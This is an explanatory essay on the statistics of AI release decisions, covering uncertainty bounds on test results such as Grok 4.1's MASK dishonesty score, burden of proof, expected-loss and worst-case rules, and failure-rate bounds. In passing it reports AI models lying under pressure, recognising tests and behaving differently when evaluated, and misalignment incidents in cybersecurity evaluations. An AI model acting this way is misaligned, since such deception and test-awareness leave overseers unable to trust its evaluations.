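# Calibration and Sharpness of Uncertainty Bounds in AI Deployment Decisions

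## Calibration, sharpness and the decision to release a model

Before releasing a new model, AI developers usually test it to estimate how often it fails in some harmful way, or how much it could help someone do something dangerous. Because a test has a limited number of questions, the estimate has some error, and an uncertainty bound is a limit on how large that error plausibly is. Developers and regulators want these bounds because they compare the estimates with thresholds, which are levels of failure or capability above which they would hold the model back or add safeguards first. Statisticians judge bounds by their calibration and sharpness. Calibration is how closely the stated rate at which the bounds are right matches the actual rate, and sharpness is how narrow the bounds are. A well-calibrated bound may still be too wide to show which side of the threshold the model is on.

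In August 2025, xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, published a risk management framework that made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025). MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The evaluator asks each question in a setting that gives the model a reason to lie, asks again in a separate setting to establish what the model believes, and compares the answers. An answer counts as a lie if it explicitly contradicts a belief the model holds consistently. In November, xAI released Grok 4.1 in two configurations. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 0.49 for the configuration that reasons before it answers and 0.46 for the one that answers directly. The older Grok 4 had scored 0.43.

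The model passed because 0.49 is less than 0.50 and xAI's condition makes no allowance for error. The card contains no interval. But if the 1,000 questions are independent draws from a large pool of similar questions, the standard binomial formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.52 for the reasoning configuration. This interval includes the threshold, so the result is inconclusive. For the direct configuration, the interval is about 0.43 to 0.49, which is below the threshold.

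The MASK score should come with an interval, because the 1,000 questions matter only as a sample of the situations in which a model might lie. The condition could fairly be read as being about MASK itself, though it would be strange to want to know only that. On that reading, the score on those questions is the true value, and only the randomness of the model's answers is left to estimate.

### What a 95% interval means

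Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value. For a frequentist confidence interval, the 95% describes the procedure. If xAI repeatedly drew 1,000 new questions and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. This doesn't mean the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 0.46 and 0.52, because frequentists treat the rate as a fixed number, which the interval either contains or doesn't.

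A Bayesian credible interval is a statement about the rate itself. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible rates before seeing the test results, and updates it on those results. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the updated probability. With a flat prior, the interval for Grok 4.1 is almost the same, 0.46 to 0.52, but the analyst can now add that the rate has about a 74% probability of being below one half, which is much closer to what someone deciding on a release wants to know. However, another analyst with a different prior may get a different figure from the same data, and credible intervals built on a bad prior can miss the true rate far more than 5% of the time.

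For safety, usually only the upper end of the interval matters, because a low dishonesty rate is no reason to hold a model back. Evaluators therefore often report a one-sided upper bound, a value that the true rate exceeds only with a small stated error rate. Putting the whole 5% error on one side moves the bound slightly closer to the estimate, to about 0.516 for the reasoning configuration of Grok 4.1 and 0.486 for the direct one. The bound for the reasoning configuration is still above 0.50. At a measured rate of 0.49, the test would need around 6,800 questions to bring the upper bound below 0.50. Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on how bad it would be to release the model wrongly or to hold it back wrongly.

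Some published ranges have no defined coverage probability. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic compared the recent pace of its models' improvement with the earlier pace. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models it took as the point where the trend bent. The threshold of concern was a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI itself. The range resembles the xAI case because it contains 2, but the three breakpoints aren't a random sample, so no particular share of such ranges should be expected to contain the true value. The range is useful for showing how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices.

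### Why calibration is worthless alone

Suppose a forecaster has to give 95% intervals for the failure rates of many models. Without examining any of them, the forecaster picks 95% of the models at random and reports the whole range from 0 to 1 for each, then reports an empty set for each of the rest. The whole range always contains the true failure rate and the empty set never does, so the coverage meets the 95% target exactly.

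Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 rounds of a task like weather forecasting. In each round, a computer drew the current state of the atmosphere from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the observation from a normal distribution centred on that state, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows the state and forecasts the second distribution exactly. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the state and always forecasts the long-run distribution of observations, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both forecasters' 90% intervals contain the observation 90% of the time, but the ideal forecaster's intervals are 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's are 4.7.

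Another forecaster in the simulation, based on an example by the meteorologist Hamill, assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student aims half a unit too high, one aims half a unit too low, and one gives too wide a spread. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors offset each other over the long run, so the stated and actual frequencies agree to within about a third of a percentage point. The standard check, a histogram of where each observation fell within its forecast distribution, was nearly flat for all these forecasters and couldn't distinguish them. Good average calibration therefore offers little reassurance for release decisions, because a developer's bounds could be too low for risky models and too high for harmless ones, and the pooled record would still look fine.

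Gneiting and colleagues proposed "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". Under this rule, the calibrated forecaster with the narrowest distributions is best. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues had earlier written in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (2004) that sharp prediction intervals should be shorter on average than those from a naive forecast. For a failure rate, the most naive interval runs from 0 to 1.

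The interval score puts both properties into one number. For an interval that should contain the true value with probability 1 − α, it is

width + (2/α) × the distance by which the interval misses

and lower is better. An interval that covers the true value pays only for its width. The factor 2/α makes honesty the best policy. Raising the upper end by a small step adds that step to the width, and saves 2/α times the step whenever the truth lies higher still. The two balance when the chance of a higher truth is exactly α/2, which is where the upper end of a central interval belongs.

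With α = 0.1, the factor is 20. One evaluator gives an interval for the failure rate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, which is four units wide if we measure in powers of ten. Another gives 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, which is one unit wide. The true rate is about 1.6 in 10,000. The wide interval covers it and scores 4. The narrow one misses by 0.2 units and scores 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5, which is worse. It would have scored better than the wide interval if it had missed by less than 0.15 units.

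The score doesn't depend on where the threshold is. If the threshold is 1 in 100, both intervals lie entirely below it, and the four units of width don't harm the decision. If it is 1 in 10,000, the wide interval doesn't settle whether the model is below it, while someone who trusted the narrow one would release a model that is above the threshold, which is a false clearance. So a wide interval can be good enough for a decision when the threshold is far away, and a better score doesn't always lead to a better decision.

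### Checking calibration without outcomes

Anyone can measure an interval's width, and so its sharpness, as soon as it is published. Calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the events, as Gneiting and colleagues stress, so an evaluator can check it only with pairs of forecasts and outcomes. Weather forecasters collect such pairs every day, but evaluators seldom get an outcome to compare with a forecast of a released model's danger. A year without a catastrophe does little to confirm a developer's estimate that the chance of one was below 1 in 1,000, because such a year would also be likely if the chance were 1 in 50.

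Each release also provides only about one case for checking calibration. Even if the true value became known after every release, it would take 29 releases in a row with the truth inside the interval to rule out, at the usual 5% error rate, that the supposed 95% intervals contain the truth only 90% of the time. This calculation also assumes that releases are independent, but a developer that reuses its tests from one model to the next will tend to repeat its mistakes.

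Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this problem in *Declare and Justify* for forecasts of what future models will be able to do. They wrote that evaluators could earn trust through a track record, but that such records "do not exist", and that there may be too few generations of models to build one before dangerous models appear. Estimates of harm face the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data", and the company uses them mainly to rank scenarios.

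Events sometimes lead developers to revise a risk estimate. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents were warning signs, not catastrophes, so they are evidence about the risk but can't be used to test the rating. The rating would be hard to test in any case because it is expressed in words.

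The case for the calibration of Grok 4.1's interval depends on a mathematical assumption, whereas weather forecasters can check their calibration against a record of outcomes. If the questions are independent random draws, the formula gives coverage of about 95%, but later observations may not reveal whether that assumption has failed.

### Errors outside the interval

The formula covers sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of questions and shrinks as the test gets longer. Other errors stay the same size however long the test is, and some are mistakes. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that its earlier refusal results, meant to cover several languages, had come from English prompts only. The changelog of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists corrected results for MASK and other tests, dated five days after the card's original date.

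A test may also be unrepresentative of what the decision is about. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. One can predict a similar score on further questions from that set, but real attacks aren't drawn from that set. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic went further, writing that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". If the critic is right, an upper bound of 0.40 would have been no more reassuring about that risk than 0.516. xAI itself warns in its framework that a model may behave differently if it can recognise that it is being tested.

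Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a class of software vulnerability. The Naptime project then gave the same model better scaffolding (the tools and instructions around it), and the rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A larger test under the original conditions would have produced a sharper interval around 5%, which would have been correct for those conditions but badly misleading about what the model could do.

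Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but never upper ones, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. This is right about everything a model might do under any conditions, but too strong for a narrower claim, such as what attackers with a given budget could get out of the model. They allow that testers who reliably outdo the attackers could assess misuse. Such testers need time and computing power. The external cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's Mythos Preview card did not meet this requirement. Performance was still rising at the token limit, the cap on how much text the model could process, so the card treats the results as lower bounds.

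Before releasing a model, a developer also needs to address the errors that a sampling interval doesn't cover. Engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many AI safety cases assume that a model which doesn't show a capability in testing is unlikely to cause harm with it, and a sampling interval doesn't test that assumption. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend such assumptions, with review by outside experts, and that development stop where the defence is inadequate. They also think that many of these assumptions can't be well justified at present, so a regulator who adopted the proposal as written would have to halt much frontier development.

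## Setting the decision rule before measuring

A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns an estimate and its bound into a decision. Some gates, like xAI's for Grok 4.1, compare only the estimate with the threshold. Measurement scientists call this simple acceptance. Under this rule, a decision has up to a 50% chance of being wrong when the measured value is very close to the limit, according to *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML).

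Fixing the gate before testing matters because a developer who chose the error rate after seeing the score could report a pass with correct arithmetic. For example, Grok 4.1's reasoning configuration fails with a 95% upper bound, but its 70% upper bound is 0.498, just below the threshold of 0.50. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting even earlier, by specifying which decisions depend on an evaluation before building it.

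### Three possible results

An interval can lie entirely below the threshold, lie entirely above it, or contain it. *Statistical methods* (2022), an International Organization for Standardization guideline for checking anything from motor oil to shipments of apples, classifies these results as conforming, non-conforming or inconclusive. It recommends a second round of measurement only when the first interval contains the threshold. If the combined result is still inconclusive, the guideline gives no rule for what to do next.

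At xAI's threshold of 0.50, the standard error for a test of 1,000 questions is about 0.016. A one-sided 95% bound lies 1.65 standard errors, or 0.026, from the estimate. The upper bound is below 0.50 when the measured rate is under 0.474, and the lower bound is above 0.50 when the measured rate is over 0.526. Measured rates between these values are undecided, including the 0.49 for Grok 4.1's reasoning configuration.

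This margin, which metrologists call a guard band, makes wrong acceptances less likely but wrong rejections more likely. Compared with simple acceptance, it cuts the chance of passing a model with a true rate of 0.51 from about a quarter to about 1%, but it also cuts the chance of passing a model with a true rate of 0.49, which meets the condition, from about three quarters to 16%. ISO accepts this drawback. Its guideline also excludes measurement uncertainty from the limit itself. Otherwise a regulator might build a margin into the limit, a developer might add another in the gate, and nobody would know how cautious the whole rule was.

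Whether an interval is narrow enough depends on how far the estimate is from the threshold. If a test has a standard error of 10 percentage points and the estimate is 20 points below the threshold, the upper bound is also below the threshold, which decides the result. If the standard error is half a point and the estimate is 0.3 points below, the result is undecided, although the interval is 20 times narrower. The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the distance. For xAI's threshold, a measured rate of 0.40 would need 65 questions, 0.46 would need about 420, and 0.499 would need 680,000.

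A limit on width alone therefore doesn't guarantee a decision. In legal metrology, inspectors can use simple acceptance for measuring instruments if the uncertainty (two standard errors) is at most a third of the permitted error. By analogy, the 1,000-question test would easily meet this requirement, since two standard errors are 0.03 and a third of the threshold is 0.17, but the result for the reasoning configuration is still undecided.

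### The burden of proof

When a result is undecided, the burden of proof determines whether the model is released. If a developer may release a model only after showing that the upper bound is below the threshold, an undecided result means a hold. If a regulator may stop a release only after showing that the lower bound is above the threshold, an undecided result means release. A less precise test makes undecided results more likely, so it makes a hold more likely under the first rule and release more likely under the second.

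Manufacturers use both rules, which appear together in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), the Indian edition of an ISO standard for machined parts. If the measurement is inconclusive, a supplier who has to prove that a part meets its specification must reject it, while a customer who wants to prove that the same part fails must accept it. Uncertainty "always counts against the party who is verifying", so whoever makes the measurement benefits from making it more precise.

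The decision rule can give a developer a strong incentive to choose a longer or shorter test. Suppose a model's true dishonesty rate is 0.45 and its developer must prove that the rate is below xAI's threshold. The model would pass a 1,000-question test about 93% of the time but a 100-question test only about a quarter of the time, so the developer has good reason to pay for the longer one. Now suppose the true rate is 0.55 and the model is deployed unless a test proves that the rate is above the threshold. The longer test would prove this about 93% of the time and the shorter one about a quarter of the time, so a developer who chooses the test does better with the shorter one.

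AI developers usually test their own models, so a rule that requires proof of danger reverses the manufacturing principle, because uncertainty then helps the party making the measurement. *Taking control* (2023) makes a related objection to responsible scaling policies, under which companies commit to adding safeguards once tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It argues that these policies "reverse the burden of proof" and proposes that developers using more than a certain amount of computing power should have to show safety first. *Affirmative safety* (2024) develops this idea into a scheme where regulators set the thresholds and developers present evidence that they are below them. The evidence would include the developer's information security and emergency planning as well as test results.

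*Taking control* concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety", so under this scheme a strict burden on developers would put almost every frontier model on hold, however safe it was.

Sometimes there is also good reason to place the burden on the other side. The OIML guide describes a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only at a measured speed of 107 km/h or more. Some speeding drivers go free, which does limited harm, and very few innocent drivers are fined. A wrongly released model could do much more harm than a driver at 106 km/h, so the example doesn't transfer directly, but in both cases the burden should fall on the side whose error would be worse.

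Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled what happens over time when policy waits for proof of danger. They put danger on a single scale and take the highest level that any test has revealed as the estimate. The estimate can never exceed the truth, so it is a lower bound. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity k, the chance of having noticed that a model is a distance d past the threshold is

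1 − exp(−k × d)

With k = 1, a model half a unit past the threshold has a 39% chance of being detected, and the chance reaches 95% only at three units. Policy responses therefore come late, and even later if tests become less sensitive at higher levels of danger. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting funding between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers to cap the delay.

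The same formula can also work for a rule that requires proof of safety. The estimate has a 95% chance of being within 3/k of the truth, so adding 3/k to it gives a 95% upper bound. This partly answers Barnett and Thiergart's objection that evaluations give only lower bounds. But it requires knowing k, which Bova and colleagues say will usually be difficult to measure.

### Weighing the two errors

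A burden of proof says which error is worse but not by how much. The expected-loss rule uses the actual costs. Let p be the probability that a model is above the threshold, C_release the cost of a false clearance and C_hold the cost of a false hold. Releasing the model costs p × C_release on average, and holding it costs (1 − p) × C_hold. Releasing is cheaper when

p < C_hold / (C_hold + C_release)

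If a false hold carries a loss of 1 and a false clearance a loss of 99, the developer should hold the model when the probability of danger is above 1%. At a probability of 5%, the expected loss is 0.95 for holding and 4.95 for releasing, so the developer should hold the model even though it is probably safe.

The rule also shows what a conventional 95% bound implies about the relative harm of the two errors. With a normal estimate and a flat prior, the upper bound is below the threshold exactly when the probability of danger is below 5%, which is the right cut-off if a false clearance is 19 times as bad as a false hold. Someone who thinks the ratio is 99 should use a 99% bound. For the reasoning configuration of Grok 4.1, the probability that the true MASK dishonesty rate was above one half was about 26%. Releasing it on the MASK result was the better choice only if a false clearance is less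 than about three times as bad as a false hold. That ratio may be reasonable for a dishonesty score, but it would be hard to defend for help with biological weapons.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same rule to calculate how much evidence a test must supply. If L is the ratio of the two costs, the developer should release when the odds of danger are at most 1/L. If the starting odds are even and L = 100, the test result has to reduce the odds by a factor of 100. If the starting odds are lower, a smaller reduction is enough.

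#### What a test is worth

Information has value here only if it could change the decision. At a 5% probability of danger, the developer would hold and lose 0.95 on average. With perfect information it would lose nothing, so perfect information is worth 0.95, and no real test can be worth more. The value of perfect information is highest at the cut-off, where it is 0.99, and falls on both sides. At a 0.1% probability of danger it is only about 0.1, because releasing without further testing is already close to the best possible choice.

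Suppose a real test gives a clean result for 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. After a clean result, the probability of danger falls from 5% to 0.6%, and the developer releases the model. The average loss, counting both kinds of error, is 0.59, which is 0.36 lower than without the test. A weaker test gives a clean result for 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones. A clean result then reduces the probability of danger only to 1.7%. The developer would hold the model back whatever the result, so the test has no value for this decision, although it carries information.

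*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) discusses how regulators should compare the burden of an evaluation with what it reveals, and concludes that informational value has too many dimensions for a single metric. The calculation above gives a single number for a single decision with stated costs, but the paper's conclusion applies more strongly when many people will use the same evaluation for different decisions, or when they cannot agree on the starting probability.

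The expected-loss rule depends heavily on the probability of danger, which a confidence interval doesn't supply. It also needs the ratio of the loss from deploying a dangerous system to the loss from holding back a safe one, though often a rough ratio is enough. At a 5% probability of danger, holding is right for any ratio above 19, so people who put the ratio at 50 and people who put it at 50,000 can agree to hold.

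### Worst-case rules

A decision-maker who doesn't trust any single probability can use a rule based on the worst case. Requiring a 95% upper bound below the threshold is one such rule. The chance of a false clearance is at most 5%, however far above the threshold the true value is, and the calculation doesn't involve a prior.

Limiting false clearances isn't enough, because a developer could do that by never releasing anything. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) makes this point about a related problem, deciding whether an automated workflow should release its output or keep checking it. Its method, set to an error rate of 10%, made no false releases on tasks the workflow couldn't solve and released output on 77% of the feasible ones. A proposal for a release gate should include how often the gate would clear a model at the threshold and how often it would clear one comfortably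 below it.

Other worst-case rules take costs into account. Suppose the costs are again 1 and 99, and experts agree only that the probability of danger is between 0.1% and 1.5%. The average cost could be as high as 1.49 for releasing and 1.00 for holding, so a decision-maker who minimises the highest possible average cost would hold. One who minimises the largest possible regret, meaning how much more an action costs on average than the best action, would release. Releasing could cost up to 0.5 more than holding, if the probability is 1.5%, while holding could cost up to 0.9 more than releasing, if it is 0.1%. A decision-maker who settled on the middle probability, 0.8%, and minimised expected loss would also release.

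These rules don't need a prior, but they do need a range that people can defend. If the range extends to 100%, both cost-based rules always hold the model, because a false clearance is the worse error. A test can change that decision only if it narrows the range. People then have to agree on which values are possible instead of on a best estimate, and that can be just as hard.

Economists have applied worst-case reasoning to regulators who know less than the companies they regulate. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models a company that learns whether a technology is harmful by developing it, and can't undo what it has developed. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns, so it judges each policy by the learning process that would be worst for society. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that people can also learn by waiting. In this model, the robust rule for any company learning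 process or preferences is an adaptive speed limit. It slows development to preserve the option of halting later, and the cap changes as evidence arrives.

The models depend on the decision being irreversible. Publishing an AI model's weights meets this condition, since nobody can recall the copies. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it, though harm already done would remain.

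### Probability dilution and false confidence

The expected-loss rule relies on the calculated probability of danger, which satellite operators have found can be misleading. When two objects are about to pass each other in orbit, operators use tracking data to calculate the probability of a collision. Past a certain point, worse data lower the calculated probability. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) explain this effect, known as probability dilution, in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*.

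A collision occurs only if the true distance between the centres of the two objects is less than their combined radius, R. The tracking data give an estimate of the distance with some standard deviation, S. As S grows, the probability spreads over a larger area, and less of it falls on the small region where the objects collide. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the probability of collision is only

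1 − exp(−R² / 2S²)

When S is ten times R, this is 0.5%, so the operator will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even when they are about to collide. Such ratios are common because satellites are metres across and the errors in their positions are often hundreds of metres.

A very low alarm threshold helps, but it still misses collisions when S is large relative to R. A NASA group treats any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold would catch 91% of head-on collisions when S is 10 times R, 65% when S is 20 times R, and none when S is more than about 34 times R.

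They also proved a general result, the false confidence theorem. Under mild conditions, for any true value and any confidence level below 100%, a probability distribution calculated from the data will almost always give at least that much confidence to some false statement. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the distribution puts almost no probability on it. Probabilities must add up to one, so nearly all of it goes to the false statement that the true value lies outside the region.

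Martin noted in *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023) that many statisticians found this too trivial to matter. The objection is that nobody makes decisions about tiny regions around an unknown truth. A Bayesian could also reply that most close passes end safely, so a low probability of collision is often correct when the data are poor. That reply works for an operator who has a sound base rate and accounts for the value of better tracking data, but it helps little when an operator needs to catch the rare collision, because people do care about the small region in that case.

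#### Whether the problem carries over to release decisions

With a single threshold, worse data can make a dangerous model look less clearly dangerous, but can't make it look safe. The dangerous region is everything above the threshold, so it has no upper limit for a wider distribution to extend past. Suppose an estimate has a normal distribution and lies one unit above the threshold. Raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 5 reduces the probability of danger from 98% to 58%. If the estimate lies one unit below, the same change raises the probability from 2% to 42%. In both cases more uncertainty moves the probability towards 50%. If the cut-off is a 1% probability of danger, the decision is to hold in all four cases.

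This is consistent with the theory in Martin (2024), *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, which notes that statements with a straight boundary, such as "the value is below the threshold", are free of false confidence. For a normal estimate with a flat prior, if the true value is exactly at the threshold, the calculated probability that it is below exceeds 99% only 1% of the time. With an informative prior, poor data leave the probability near where it started. An analyst who begins with a 0.5% probability of danger and runs a useless test ends at 0.5%, which is under the cut-off. The analyst should have to justify the prior in that case, because the prior determined the decision.

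Dilution returns when danger requires several things at once. Suppose a model could help with an attack only if it is good enough at each of ten steps, and the estimate for every step is one unit above the level needed. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability that the model is dangerous is 79%. With a standard deviation of 5, it is 0.4%, because the model has only a 58% chance of being good enough at each step and must be good enough at all ten. Under a 1% cut-off, the developer would release the model only because the tests were poor. Martin proved that false confidence affects statements of this form, where the safe region is everything outside a convex region, when the true values are on the boundary. The effect is much weaker if the errors are closely correlated, as they would be if all ten tests shared a flaw.

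The direction of the error depends on the shape of the region. Martin also considers distance from a central point in two dimensions. Noise makes this distance look too large, and in one example the calculated probability that it exceeds its true value is never below 60%. A developer who defined danger as distance from a safe reference model across several tests would therefore tend to overstate the danger.

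Balch and colleagues recommend that satellite operators draw a confidence region around each satellite, which contains its true position with a stated frequency, and manoeuvre if the regions overlap. With regions of four standard deviations, this limits the rate of collisions to 0.23%, whatever the quality of the data. Poor data make the regions larger and cause more manoeuvres. This is the three-result rule with the burden on safety. In the ten-step example, a developer would have to show that the upper bound for at least one step is below the level needed. The developer should use 99.5% bounds, because ten chances to pass at 95% could allow a false clearance up to 40% of the time.

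### Responding to an undecided result

A developer with an undecided result can test more, limit the release, add safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold, or withhold the model. The table compares these options for a model with a 5% probability of being dangerous, using the same costs as before. The figures for limited release and safeguards are invented for illustration. The limited release gives up 40% of the benefit and reduces the harm from a dangerous model to 9. The safeguards cost 0.2 and prevent 95% of the harm. The option to test more uses the better test described above.

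| Action | Cost if safe | Cost if dangerous | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 99 | 4.95 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Limited release | 0.4 | 9 | 0.83 |
| Test, then release or hold | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.59, plus the price of the test |
| Release with safeguards | 0.2 | 5.15 | 0.45 |

#### More tests

If the bound is wide because the sample is small, and the estimate isn't too close to the threshold, the natural response is to test more. But a second attempt gives a bad model another chance to pass, and ISO warns that its two-stage procedure slightly raises this risk. With two equal rounds of testing, each judged by a 95% bound on all the data so far, a model exactly at the threshold passes about 8% of the time instead of 5%. It would pass far more often if the developer kept adding questions until the bound fell below the threshold. The decision rule should therefore fix the number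 of rounds, or use a method whose error rate holds however often the developer checks the results.

Sometimes more tests of the same kind can't help. If the true value is almost at the threshold, the number of questions needed to tell which side it is on has no practical limit. If the main doubt is about elicitation, or about whether the questions resemble real use, a longer test won't reduce it.

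Some harms are also too rare to test for with a feasible number of prompts. Kaur calculated how many consecutive clean prompts would shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate by a factor of 100. The answer is 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 100, about 92,000 for 1 in 10,000, and about 921,000 for 1 in 100,000. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the feasible maximum. These figures assume that half the dangerous rate is safe. If a safe model never caused the harm at all, about half as many prompts would be enough, but the rarest harms would still require more than the maximum.

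A better test can help when a longer one would not. Kaur considers a red-team campaign, in which experts adapt their attacks as they go, that would break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If this campaign fails to break a model, the result is as informative as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If a campaign breaks 90% of both kinds of model, its failure provides no information. To find out which kind of campaign they have, evaluators need to run it against a model known to be dangerous and also estimate how often it breaks acceptable ones, which is harder.

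If a model can recognise tests and behaves differently in them, all the results depend on how the model responds to being tested. Kaur argues that collecting more results then can't reveal anything beyond that response.

#### A narrower or staged release

A limited release reduces the loss from a false clearance, perhaps from 99 to 9 if only vetted users have access. The developer also learns from real use, which may resolve questions the tests left open. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that making developers prove safety could encourage phased releases for this reason. The drawback is that everyone without access misses the benefits.

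*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game between a defender and an attacker to compare releasing a model to everyone with releasing it to defenders first. When both sides always have the same model, progress from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defender's welfare. The defender gains from being a generation ahead, so its welfare depends mainly on the gap between the two sides' models. The paper also solves the game for 150 random draws around its estimates of each model's capability, and the results support early access for defenders even when the model's exact capability is unknown. This assumes that attackers don't get the model too, and a leak or theft would remove the defender's advantage.

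#### Safeguards as if the threshold were crossed

A developer can apply the protections required for a model over the threshold without first determining whether the model is over it. Several companies have done this. With the costs in the table, this option is better than either releasing the model without those protections or holding it back, for any probability of danger between about 0.2% and 13%. A very wide interval can therefore still support a decision, because the same action is best across most of it.

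Safeguards cost money and inconvenience legitimate users, which is unnecessary if the model is safe. At a 5% probability of danger, they also have to prevent at least 85% of the harm to be better than a hold. The share of harm they prevent has to be tested and given its own bound, so the uncertainty moves from the model's capabilities to its safeguards. This is often an improvement, because a developer can repeatedly attack its own safeguards and repair them. It isn't an improvement if the feared harm comes from the model's own behaviour and the safeguards were designed to stop human misuse.

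#### A hold

Holding a model is the safest choice for that model, but users and the developer lose more the longer the hold lasts. Competition can add to these losses. If a rival releases a similar model anyway, the hold prevents little harm. Bova and colleagues list competition between developers among the barriers to useful testing, partly because it can stop people from acting on a good estimate.

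Delaying a model's release is more useful if people learn something during the delay. *Technology Speed Limits* argues that the pause in giant AI experiments proposed in a 2023 open letter would have been premature, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The second reason is stronger, since a period without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk was low. A developer that delays release because a result is inconclusive should say what it expects to learn in the meantime and which result would lead it to release the model.

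## Bounding a failure rate from pass-or-fail tests

Many safety tests record only whether the model did the harmful thing. If the tests are independent and each has the same chance of failure, a developer can calculate an exact upper bound on that chance, without the normal approximation used above for Grok 4.1. In tests for a dangerous capability, a "failure" means that the model succeeded at the dangerous task.

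### Clean records

Suppose a model fails a fraction p of the time. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance equals the chosen error rate α, which gives

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For α = 5% and n = 300, the bound is 0.99%. A model that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about −ln(α)/n. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the 95% bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so at 95% confidence, 3,000 tests without a failure give a bound of about 0.1%, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million.

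Some evaluators use the rule to plan their tests. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on networks, plans a few hundred runs per condition to show that some agents cause damage in less than 1% of runs. Many test suites are much smaller. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), practitioners are commonly advised to assemble 10 to 50 varied cases. If a system passes every case, the upper bound on its failure rate is 26% with 10 random cases and 5.8% with 50. Such suites are meant to find bugs in unusual situations and may do that well, but they can't show that failures are rare.

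Kaur applied the formula to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model passes all 520, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. That is low enough for a threshold of 1% but not for one of 1 in 1,000, because a model failing at that rate would still have a 59% chance of passing every test. Of the eight public test suites Kaur examined, seven have the 299 prompts needed for a 1% threshold, but none has the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. This compares only the suites' sizes, and some of them measure other things, such as whether a model refuses harmless requests.

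### When some tests fail

If a model fails k of its n tests, the developer can ask how high the true rate could be and still produce a record this good at least 5% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is the value of p that solves

P(k or fewer failures in n tests) = α

With k = 0, this is the formula for a clean record. One failure in 300 tests raises the bound from 0.99% to about 1.6%, and two failures raise it to about 2.1%.

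*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that the bound falls below the true failure rate in at most 5% of evaluations. The bound is too low only when the model's record is so good that, at the true rate, a record at least that good would occur less than 5% of the time.

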